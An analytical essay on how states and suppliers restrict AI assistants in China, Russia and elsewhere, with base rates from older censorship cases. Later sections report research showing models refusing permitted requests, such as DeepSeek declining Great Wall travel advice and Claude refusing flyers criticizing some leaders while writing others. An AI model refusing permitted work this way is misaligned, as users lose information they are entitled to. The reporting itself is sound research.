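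China could also use methods that weaker states could not, while Iran ended up shutting down the whole internet, so an average across the two countries describes neither. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the main essay of Freedom House's yearly survey, reports that Iranian telecommunications companies then sold access at five times the normal price and required customers to agree to surveillance (Vesteinsson, 2026).

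Later censors can learn from earlier ones, which would make old cases a poor guide. Kerr found that internet restrictions cluster among neighbouring states and states with similar cultural values, and she attributes part of this to governments learning from one another. Endings in the table have not become more common over time, as they should have if learning were making states faster. There were 2 endings in 82 case-years up to 2010 and none in the 102 since, or one if Telegram's daily audience in Russia stays down. But this is a weak test, because China, which has had the most practice, contributes no case-years after 2010, so a faster China would not appear in these figures.

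#### Is half the right threshold?

States may care about only part of a service's use. According to Levada Center's survey *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), about a tenth of Russians got their news from Telegram channels in July 2026, half as many as before the block. The Kremlin's complaint was largely about the channels, so Russia may already have achieved much of what it wanted, even though Telegram kept about four fifths of its monthly users in June.

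The fall might also reverse. In August, 63 percent of Russians told the Levada Center they had experienced trouble with messengers in the past month, 11 points fewer than in March, and a fifth said the trouble had seriously complicated their lives. Fewer people may be having trouble because they have found workarounds or have moved to Max and no longer try the others.

A larger difficulty is that use and political danger can move in opposite directions. The political scientists Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann, whose work Vanderhill describes in *Autocracy and Resistance in the Internet Age* (2020), found no statistical relationship between the spread of the internet and changes in democracy scores across all authoritarian countries from 1993 to 2010. In a later study of thousands of protests, they found that wider internet access made protests less likely to begin but helped them last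 and spread once they had begun. Vanderhill notes that much of this research relied on data from before the spread of social media. Even so, a government could halve the use of a technology and gain very little, or leave it alone for years and then see it help a protest spread. The threshold of half is therefore useful for comparing cases but is a poor measure of whether a government is satisfied.

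### What data from many countries add

The largest check on this small sample comes from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), whose country experts rate governments' behaviour every year. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) combines six of these ratings into an index. They cover censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and promoting state-controlled alternatives to social media.

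Their ranking covers roughly ninety authoritarian regimes that existed between 2000 and 2017. Of the countries in the table, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia are among the dozen with the highest average scores, Russia falls near the middle, and Belarus, Mozambique and Singapore score much lower. Eight of the thirteen cases come from states that restrict digital communication more than almost any others. If effort matters, a typical authoritarian government would do worse at neutralizing a technology than these states did.

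Frantz and colleagues also rated governments' technical capacity separately from their actual repression. Dictatorships repressed more than their capacity would predict, probably because crude measures such as internet shutdowns take little skill. This would explain how Eritrea and Tajikistan can score high on repression with modest means. Nearly any state can therefore take first measures, but suppressing one service for long while keeping the rest of the internet working seems to require much more capacity.

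The estimate of repression's effect comes from comparing each regime with itself over time, allowing for population, the leader's years in power and other differences. A dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of facing at least one anti-government protest in a given year. When its repression score rose by one unit, slightly more than one standard deviation, that chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points the following year. The effect is real but modest, since protests remained more likely than not, and it is consistent with control reducing unwelcome activity without ending it.

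The evidence on survival is weaker. Regimes with higher scores were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, but this result disappeared under some other statistical methods. When a regime increased its own repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed. Digital repression also tended to rise with torture and political killings, so a government that filters more does not necessarily arrest fewer people.

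None of this measures how many people kept using a technology, because the V-Dem experts rate the censor's behaviour, and a government can try hard to censor and still fail. For example, Iran's Freedom House score for internet freedom fell this year from 13 to 9 out of 100, Radio Farda reports, yet satellite dishes remain on most Iranian roofs three decades after the government banned them.

Between 2001 and 2017, authoritarian regimes collapsed at a rate of 3.8 percent a year, or about 18 percent over five years, more than three times the 5 percent estimated for suppression. Regimes such as China's are far more durable than average, so the comparison doesn't apply directly to them. But in many countries, the government may fall before the technology is suppressed. Vesteinsson reports that the two countries with the largest gains in internet freedom in 2026 were Bangladesh and the Gambia,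 both of which had removed repressive leaders.

Freedom House's survey found conditions worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in 8, the sixteenth yearly decline in a row. This supports the view that first measures keep spreading. But these 38 countries are not a random sample either. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 others this year and chose the 38 to represent a range of regions, regimes and types of control.

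Vesteinsson also describes Australia's ban on children under 16 using major social media platforms, which began in December 2025. The companies cooperated and had deleted around 5 million accounts by March 2026, but 85 percent of the under-16s questioned in one early survey were still using social media. Australia was not censoring political news, and few of these children risked punishment, so the case belongs at the edge of the reference class at best. It does show that widespread use can survive a first measure even in a rich, capable democracy where the companies comply.

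### Which class to count in

Whether to count Australia is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with the class one puts it in, and often no fact settles which class is right. Many philosophers have treated this as a defect of one theory, which defines probability as frequency in a class. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the main rival theories have versions of the same problem. If he is right, a forecaster can't escape it by calling the estimate a degree of belief.

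The Russian cases show how much the choice of reference class can matter. Those among the thirteen cases include no clear suppression in 56 case-years. But of the five large foreign online services that Russia has blocked or slowed, Instagram and Facebook lost more than half of their audience within a few years, while YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram had not done so by the last monthly or survey figures. A hosted AI assistant could reasonably go in either class.

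*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem is easier to reduce when predictions are made for many individuals at once, although no purely statistical tool can solve it for a single individual. Someone forecasting the fate of AI assistants in fifty countries could compare the forecasts with events and correct them as a group, but could not do this with a forecast for Russia alone.

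A rough base rate can still be better than none. In an extract published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only her city. The best guess is the average for women there, and if you learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you should adjust upward from that average. In his view, a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that a forecast built from the details is far off. He says his favourite success with the method, a forecast for a team he had worked on, was so accurate that it must have been a fluke and proves nothing.

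*From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to compare non-routine projects with a class of similar ones, in addition to making their usual forecasts. This comparison is easier for projects than for censorship, because many projects end within a few years and have a known cost, while nine of the eleven usable censorship cases have not clearly ended.

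If suppression means that use falls below half its peak, the variants of the estimate give a 5 to 15 percent chance that a technology that already has a mass audience is suppressed within five years, and the small sample alone allows anything from 1 to 18 percent. A forecaster who starts at 90 percent for a country other than China, because filters have improved so much, needs to explain why the new case is so unlike Soviet radio, Iranian dishes and Russian VPNs. Starting at zero ignores satellite television and Tor in China. For China, the average over all countries is the wrong place to start, because in both cases with a measurable peak, use fell below half of it within six years, and China stopped five foreign messengers before they reached one.

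## How states and suppliers have limited access to AI assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Chinese regulators took their first known measure against it 84 days later. The median lag before a first measure against the older technologies was five years. Other censoring states have been slower to act on AI assistants, and Russia decided in June 2026 not to ban foreign ones. But ChatGPT and its American rivals are hard to use in China, Russia and Iran whatever the governments there do, because their developers refuse to serve those countries.

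| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Released ChatGPT, but not for China, Russia or Iran |
| February 2023 | China | Told large technology firms not to offer ChatGPT |
| March–April 2023 | Italy | A privacy order took ChatGPT offline for four weeks |
| August 2023 | China | Rules for public generative AI services took effect |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries |
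| September 2025 | Anthropic | Barred firms controlled from unsupported regions |
| January–May 2026 | Iran | Two internet shutdowns cut off assistants with everything else |
| 1 September 2026 | Russia | AI law took effect without a ban on foreign models |
| 6–7 September 2026 | Unknown | chatgpt.com failed in Russia for some hours |
| October–November 2026 | Anthropic | Identity checks closed accounts of Russian users |

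### China acts within twelve weeks

In the first months after ChatGPT's release, people in China reached it through VPNs or through mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat. Dozens of mini-programs claimed to offer ChatGPT, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services*. Users of these mini-programs didn't need to find a VPN or open a foreign account.

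Regulators acted against these intermediaries. According to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by ThePrint, they told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and required technology companies to report to them before launching their own chatbots. Tencent suspended mini-programs. The regulators did not publish the instruction, and Nikkei Asia relied on unnamed sources. Georgetown Security Studies Review dates the instruction to 22 February 2023. That week, the state-owned China Daily warned on social media that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation.

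The government then set terms for domestic replacements. Its interim rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They let regulators order technical action against a foreign service that breaks Chinese law. According to Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023), China's requirements promote "core socialist values" and keep ChatGPT out of Chinese services.

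Chinese assistants now have a mass audience. The official count of generative AI users rose from about 249 million at the end of 2024 to 602 million a year later, or 42.8 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that the research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of stand-alone AI apps in May 2026. ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. These add up to 679 million, so many people use more than one.

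Nobody has published a reliable count of ChatGPT's users in China, so there is no peak to compare later use with and no way to calculate a suppression lag. The case resembles that of WhatsApp and Signal, which China also blocked before they had a mass audience there.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese users miss the foreign assistants. *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (China Daily, 2025) cites an official survey in which more than 90 percent of users choose a domestic model first. But people may not tell an official survey that they prefer a service they need a VPN to reach, and most have never had the chance to compare. In South Korea, which has domestic assistants and does not keep foreign ones out, ChatGPT and Gemini are the two most used (S&P Global, 2026). The Chinese market would probably look different if American companies were able and willing to compete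 in it.

### Iran, Vietnam and Italy

Iran has twice cut off AI assistants by shutting down the internet. The first nationwide shutdown of 2026 came just over three years after ChatGPT's release. The government was trying to stop Iranians from communicating at all, and assistants hosted abroad became unreachable along with everything else. A state can therefore neutralize hosted assistants at a few hours' notice if it is willing to lose its banking links and foreign trade too. The shutdown doesn't count as a first measure against assistants in particular, and no such measure is on record for Iran.

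In a 2023 survey of 70 countries, Freedom House named Vietnam, with China and Russia, as one of three governments that had moved to make chatbots reinforce their censorship. It expected more to follow. There is no record of Vietnam blocking a foreign assistant, and Russian state media don't list it among the countries excluded by Anthropic, the American company that makes the assistant Claude.

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy became the first Western country to restrict it. The country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. The service returned on 28 April after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls. Italy was not censoring news, so its restriction, like Australia's social media ban, is a borderline case in the reference class.

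Four years without a block isn't unusual, since only five of the twelve older cases with a dated first measure had reached that measure by the end of the fourth year. States that have done nothing about assistants so far may be in the position Russia was in with WhatsApp in 2013, twelve years before it acted.

### Russia's AI law

In March 2026 the Russian government published a draft law that covered nearly everything to do with AI, including individual rights, intellectual property and the duties of companies that build or use AI systems. Lawyers, businesses and even organizations close to the government attacked it. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) write in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that several interest groups seemed to have written different parts independently, and that the draft gave officials many new powers without solving any of the industry's legal problems.

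By June a much narrower bill had replaced it. The newspaper Izvestia, which saw the final version, reported on 22 June that Russia had dropped the idea of banning foreign models. Businesses could still choose their own technology. The government would decide where sensitive sectors must use Russian models, and foreign systems already in use in those sectors could stay until 2032 if all their data remained in Russia. Parliament passed the bill in July, Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July, and it took effect on 1 September.

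The law applies to "large foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This is a low threshold. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes, small enough for a phone. One version of GigaChat, the assistant of the state-controlled bank Sber, has 702 billion parameters. Kuteynikov and Popovets call the threshold crude and contrast it with the European Union's, which depends mainly on how much computation went into training.

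Developers can apply for two kinds of official status, "sovereign" and "national", which have largely the same requirements. The developer must be a Russian legal entity, and Russian-owned data centres in Russia must generate and store the answers. The model must also pass a test of whether it conforms to Russian law and values. As of October, the government had not yet adopted a procedure for this test. In return, the developer gets state support and possibly a protected market.

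The final text covers models available to users in Russia, so it may apply to foreign developers as well. OpenAI could not obtain either status because it isn't a Russian company, but Russians who use ChatGPT aren't breaking this law. The government is promoting domestic AI models, as it did with the messaging app Max, but it has not yet made foreign models unusable, as it did with foreign messaging apps. Promotion alone had little effect on Telegram's audience in Russia before 2026.

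#### The failure of chatgpt.com in September

Five days after the law took effect, Russians began to complain that they could not open ChatGPT. The complaints came from 27 regions, including Moscow and St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026). The technology site Comss tested the service from five connections in Russia. Each time, the connection to chatgpt.com broke during encryption setup, before any request reached OpenAI, but openai.com still worked. Access returned after a few hours, BFM.ru (2026) reported.

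OpenAI's own restrictions are an unlikely cause, because a company that turns away visitors from Russia normally lets them connect and then shows a refusal. Deep packet inspection reads the site's name in a connection's opening message, so it would be expected to break connections to one site name at the encryption stage while another of the company's addresses still works. Russia's filters could have done this as a test or by mistake. A fault at a network company between Russia and OpenAI could also produce some of these symptoms, and five test connections can't rule that out.

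If this outage was a deliberate block, Russia took three years and nine months to introduce its first measure against AI assistants. But nobody has established who caused the outage, and the service came back the same day, so it is safer to treat Russia as not having acted yet, with a lag of more than four years.

### What a ban would cost

The usual explanation for Russia's restraint is the collateral damage a ban would cause. Companies use assistants to write software, answer customers and translate documents, so a ban would hurt the economy as well as people asking about politics. By contrast, Soviet factories did not need Radio Liberty, although jamming it interfered with some television sets.

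Russia's dependence goes deeper because its own models rely on foreign ones. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of an Alibaba Qwen model, and that T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also built their models on Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say its design is modelled on DeepSeek's. A strict ban on foreign models would therefore have affected most of the domestic ones the law was meant to support.

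Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT provide the closest thing to a measurement of this economic harm. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in VPNs and Tor rose. Their later, larger analysis had mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, and experienced ones did worse only on routine tasks. Both analyses cover the spring of 2023, when people had used assistants for a few months and companies had built very little on them. A ban today would surely do more harm, though nobody has measured how much.

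Collateral damage protects a service from being blocked only while no other service can replace it. Russian companies have already begun to replace American assistants with Chinese ones. On Kodik, a Russian AI platform, the share of requests going to Chinese models rose from 15.4 percent in May 2026 to 38 percent in November, the Russian tabloid Life.ru (2026) reported. This is one company's data, but if others are making the same change, a block on ChatGPT alone would disrupt Russian businesses less every month. The risk of collateral damage therefore protects businesses' access to some capable model much more than it protects anyone's access to a particular American one.

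A state can also give businesses the access it denies to everyone else, as Iran did when providers sold "Internet Pro" during its blackout. A government's tolerance for damage can change, as Russia's did between its two attempts to block Telegram.

### Companies that refuse to serve a country

Neither Russia nor China is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. Developers in unsupported countries could often still reach the company's models through the API until July 2024, when it began blocking that traffic.

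Anthropic also lists the countries it serves. According to Telyashev (2026) in the Russian state outlet Vesti, the list omits Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended the exclusion to any firm more than half owned by companies from those regions, wherever the firm operates. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel such firms to hand over data or help intelligence services. It also feared that the firms would use Claude's answers to train competing models (distillation).

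Anthropic published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October 2026, and the update took effect on 12 November. Russian media reported it as a new ban on employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) showed that the rule was already in place and that the list of supported countries had not changed since May. Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

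Enforcement did change that autumn. Users reported that Claude asked them to prove their identity through Persona, a service that requires a photograph of a document and a face scan. Several said Anthropic closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One of them lived in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, on a four-year visa. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's policy does not mention nationality, and the company had not commented. Some users with Chinese passports passed the same check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that access from an unsupported region can trigger a check. A trip home or a VPN server in such a region may therefore be enough.

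Since 20 November, OpenAI has also required approval for outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The rule applies everywhere, but such platforms are useful to people in excluded countries, who can pay a local intermediary without holding an OpenAI account.

#### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

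At the end of November, Russian media reported that about 90 percent of Russian Claude accounts had faced restrictions. Ivan Kopylov, a technical manager at MWS AI, gave the figure to the state news agency TASS. MWS AI belongs to MTS, which sells competing AI models in Russia.

Kopylov's firm based the estimate on industry sources, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers. None of the reports gives the size of the survey. People who lose an account are much more likely to post than people who keep theirs, and paying customers may have attracted more checks than others. The figure also counts every kind of restriction, from a request for documents to a complete block. CNews (2026) nevertheless said in its headline that up to 90 percent of Russian accounts had lost access. The business daily Vedomosti (2026) was more careful and wrote that Anthropic might have restricted them.

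Kopylov's other figure is that fewer than 5 percent of the people asked for documents passed the check. Suppose that both figures are right, that every restricted account received such a request and that everyone who failed lost access. The share of accounts still working would then be at most:

10% + (90% × 5%) = 14.5%

On that reading, Anthropic cut Claude's use in Russia to less than half of its peak within about two months, while the Russian state took four months to do the same to Telegram's daily audience. But if half of the restricted accounts still worked while their owners put off the check, use would still be at 55 percent or more of its peak, and Claude would not have crossed the threshold. Some people will also have opened new accounts or found an intermediary. The reports are evidence of a large fall in Russian use of Claude, but not of its exact size, and it is too early to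 know whether the fall will last.

### Use despite the restrictions

Before 2026, users could evade suppliers' country bans fairly easily. Kopylov said in October that OpenAI and Anthropic already barred Russia and China but did not always enforce the bans closely (Verpeta, 2026; also Vesti).

The best evidence from the early period comes from a study of scientists. In *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether researchers in excluded countries used ChatGPT less than others did. They had ChatGPT polish the abstracts of existing papers and trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". Then they ran the program on papers posted online before formal publication.

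By August 2023 about one paper in eight showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the share was higher in countries that OpenAI excluded than in those it served. This difference appeared before any major Chinese assistant was legally available to the public, so domestic substitutes can't explain it.

Exclusion clearly failed to keep ChatGPT away from these scientists. The study doesn't show that exclusion increased use, because many of the excluded countries are not English-speaking, and their researchers have more reason to want help with their English. Scientists are also better than most people at finding a VPN, and these scientists were using ChatGPT to improve their writing. Nobody has measured how many people in these countries asked an assistant about their own government.

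Some of the people who got past these limits worked for or supported the governments concerned. The Moscow Times lists several groups of Russian accounts that OpenAI closed because their owners used ChatGPT to produce propaganda. One group, closed in February 2026, belonged to Rybar, a project linked to the Russian military. Anthropic reported in 2026 that state media and government propaganda offices had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites.

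These cases support Anthropic's argument that authoritarian states will misuse the models. They also show a weakness in excluding whole regions, because an organization with a budget can buy foreign phone numbers and bank cards and hire staff abroad, while a student in Kazan may give up at the first passport check. Anthropic's published reasons concern companies that a government can compel, but its regional rule covers every resident, including the government's critics. Whether the rule is justified depends largely on whether screening could separate those companies from other users, which no company has shown it can do reliably.

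### When the sender does not want the audience

In most of the older cases, broadcasters or developers worked hard to get past state blocking. Voice of America added frequencies, the BBC added satellites, and the Tor Project and Telegram kept changing their software and addresses. Because these professionals did most of the work of evasion, users only had to buy a cheap receiver or install an app.

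American AI companies, by contrast, block users in some countries themselves. Anthropic already blocks Claude in Russia, the Russian government may one day block it too, and nobody is paid to help Russians reach it. A VPN that hides a user from Roskomnadzor may make Anthropic suspicious. A supplier also knows far more about a user than a censor watching encrypted traffic does, because it has the user's account, payment card and questions. If it asks for a passport, disguising the connection doesn't help.

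There were earlier signs of how much the sender's choices matter. Satellite television in China is one of only two clear suppressions among the older cases. Star TV had dropped BBC news from its signal there to please Beijing, though cheap cable did more to shrink satellite television's audience. In 2018, Google and Amazon disabled one of Tor's main workarounds by changing their own rules. But these were exceptions, and the base rate of 5 to 15 percent within five years comes overwhelmingly from cases in which the sender resisted.

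The base rate is therefore a poor guide to whether ChatGPT or Claude will keep its users in Russia. That depends mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic, which could change their decisions within a day. If use falls by half because a company closes accounts, the state has not neutralized the assistant, though the result may suit it just as well. When companies exclude a country, it is also hard to tell what its government would have done. Russia may have been slow to act against foreign assistants because it tolerates them, or only because too few Russians could use them to justify the effort.

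The older cases fit better when the question is whether Russians will keep using some foreign assistant, because Chinese companies do want customers in Russia. One Russian company, ArchiTech AI, expects DeepSeek, Qwen and three other Chinese models to keep growing in popularity in 2027, according to Life.ru. Like the Cold War broadcasters, the Chinese suppliers have a reason to stay reachable. But they have no quarrel with the Russian government, and they built their models under Chinese rules about what an assistant may say.

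## How states shape what AI assistants say

A state with power over the company behind an AI assistant can let people use the assistant, or even encourage them to, while making the company alter the answers. Jamming a foreign radio station covers it with noise but cannot change what the announcer says. On 2 December 2026 a Kremlin official, Boris Rapoport, told a congress of political consultants that the Russian state had to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that, by his count, more than half of the Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

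### Points of control, from the web to the finished answer

A state can influence an assistant before any company starts to build it, because models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the web. A government that publishes a great deal and deletes what it dislikes changes that text. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that after decades of deletion, Chinese-language text contains little about subjects such as protests.

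Developers then choose which available text to use. During a campaign by China's internet regulator in 2025, the company BaiChuan stopped using sources that the regulator considered questionable.

After this first training, developers train the model again on sample answers and on ratings of its own replies, which makes some replies more likely and others less likely. Developers can use the same procedure to teach a model to decline requests for bomb-making instructions and to decline questions about a massacre. This mostly changes what the model tends to say, and much of what it learned earlier remains.

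Finally, a company can add filters, separate programs that check the user's question before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user. A filter can replace a reply with a standard apology, and the company can change the filter without retraining the model. In the 2025 campaign, the Chinese security company 360 improved its filters for political content. Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's assistant, responds to some questions by suggesting a change of subject, and the conversation then disappears.

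Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals to discuss political figures into error messages, stock phrases and refusals that the model composed itself. An error message or stock phrase suggests a filter, while a composed refusal suggests training. Russia's YandexGPT, Alibaba's Qwen and the French model Mistral composed refusals much more often than the other models. Composed refusals are weak evidence of state control, because France has no such censorship and some of these refusals only meant that the model did not recognize the politician.

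### Testing the answers

China checks what AI assistants say before they open to the public. Its 2023 rules for generative AI forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the regulator before it opens. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. The regulator's teams also audit models. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, as saying that these audits focus on getting a high rate of acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions.

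The regulator can fine or close a company, so the company has good reason to block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Russia is still designing the test that its AI law requires of models seeking "sovereign" or "national" status. The government wants to base the test on a list of "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" from a presidential decree. Taking the test is voluntary, but passing it opens the way to government contracts, BFM.ru reported. In August the technology company Yandex proposed a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with reference answers. According to Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI's 'spiritual and moral values'* (2026), the security service FSB wanted to keep the tasks secret so that developers could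 not train their models to pass. Companies objected that a secret test would slow development.

On 30 November the independent channel TV Rain found the digital ministry's draft rules on a government website. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would run the test at the state's expense. Developers would have to disclose their model's design and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would compare the answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges. It would update and publish the tasks no more than once a year. The rules are due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

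If the final rules keep the tasks public, the FSB's objection will apply. A developer could train a model to give approved answers to the published questions and change little else. A model used as a judge also has biases that depend on its training text.

Russian companies already censor their AI assistants. Anna Ryzhova, a researcher at the University of Passau, told Meduza that Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin. A Ghent University study ranked YandexGPT and GigaChat highest for political censorship among 14 models (The Moscow Times, 2025). Kuteynikov and Popovets note that the main Russian developers all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. Some of them also built their models on China's Qwen, so their assistants may carry Beijing's restrictions as well as Moscow's.

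### Chinese and foreign models on the same questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events censored on social media. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model, because a model can answer differently each time.

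When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after they left out the refusals. BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 characters.

About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning that they lacked the key facts. The other models with published figures ranged from about 6 to 10 percent. BaiChuan refused most questions but had an inaccuracy rate of only 8 percent, so this measure evidently leaves refusals out. If so, at least half of DeepSeek's replies were either a refusal or completely wrong:

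36% + (64% × 22%) = 50%

The differences could have causes other than censorship, such as weaker technology or different training data. Pan and Xu tested both explanations. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, which weaker technology would not explain. When asked the questions in English, all the models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese, but their country of origin mattered far more than the language. If gaps in the Chinese-language training data were the main cause, switching to English should have reduced refusals more.

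Pan and Xu tested only nine models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which compares four Chinese models with four American ones, uses a test suited to small samples. It reassigns the country labels in every possible way and counts how often the gap between the two groups is at least as large as the real one. There are 126 ways to label four of Pan and Xu's nine models Chinese, and only one matches the four that refused most, so chance alone would produce their result less than 1 percent of the time. But the five American models come from just two families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT, so they are not five independent cases.

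ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models tested, and it was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference instead. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved a causal link. They tested the models in 2023 and 2025, and did not test Doubao or Qwen, now the two most popular AI apps in China.

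### State media in Western training data

A government can also influence an assistant made by a company it has no power over. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect in six studies. Margaret Roberts, who developed the idea of censorship as friction, is a coauthor.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages from about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part, which is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text reached the collection through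 other websites that had repeated it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave the companies' models the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases exactly, probably because those phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained copies of Llama 2, an open Meta model, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same events, or ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two sets had smaller effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that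 it is, while the model trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine raters compared the two answers, shown in the same language and without labels, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language than in English if the country had little press freedom.

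No single study settles the matter. Chinese speakers may simply write more warmly about China, and additional training on a small model only approximates how companies train large ones. The best evidence against the first objection is the comparison of the three sets of documents, in which scripted news had a stronger effect than other news about the same events. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

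Someone in China who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN will probably ask questions in Chinese, and ChatGPT's answers can differ by language. When researchers asked it in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that most people do not consider it one. In Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on the definition of democracy.

### American models and other countries' laws

In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The test covered five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

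In each place, the staff picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They asked for seven things about each target, including a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and an opinion on whether to support it. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, repeated each request five times and switched off the cloud providers' content filters. They collected 13,524 answers in March 2026. Software identified the refusals and agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal.

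The models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. For both groups, they refused 41 percent of requests for opinions and nearly all requests involving violence.

| Model (developer) | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
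| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all fifteen requests for flyers criticizing Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king by name. It wrote all ten criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III. Refusals from several models cited a policy against criticizing any world leader, but the same models criticized leaders of permissive countries. Models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable, and the Board could not say what caused the pattern.

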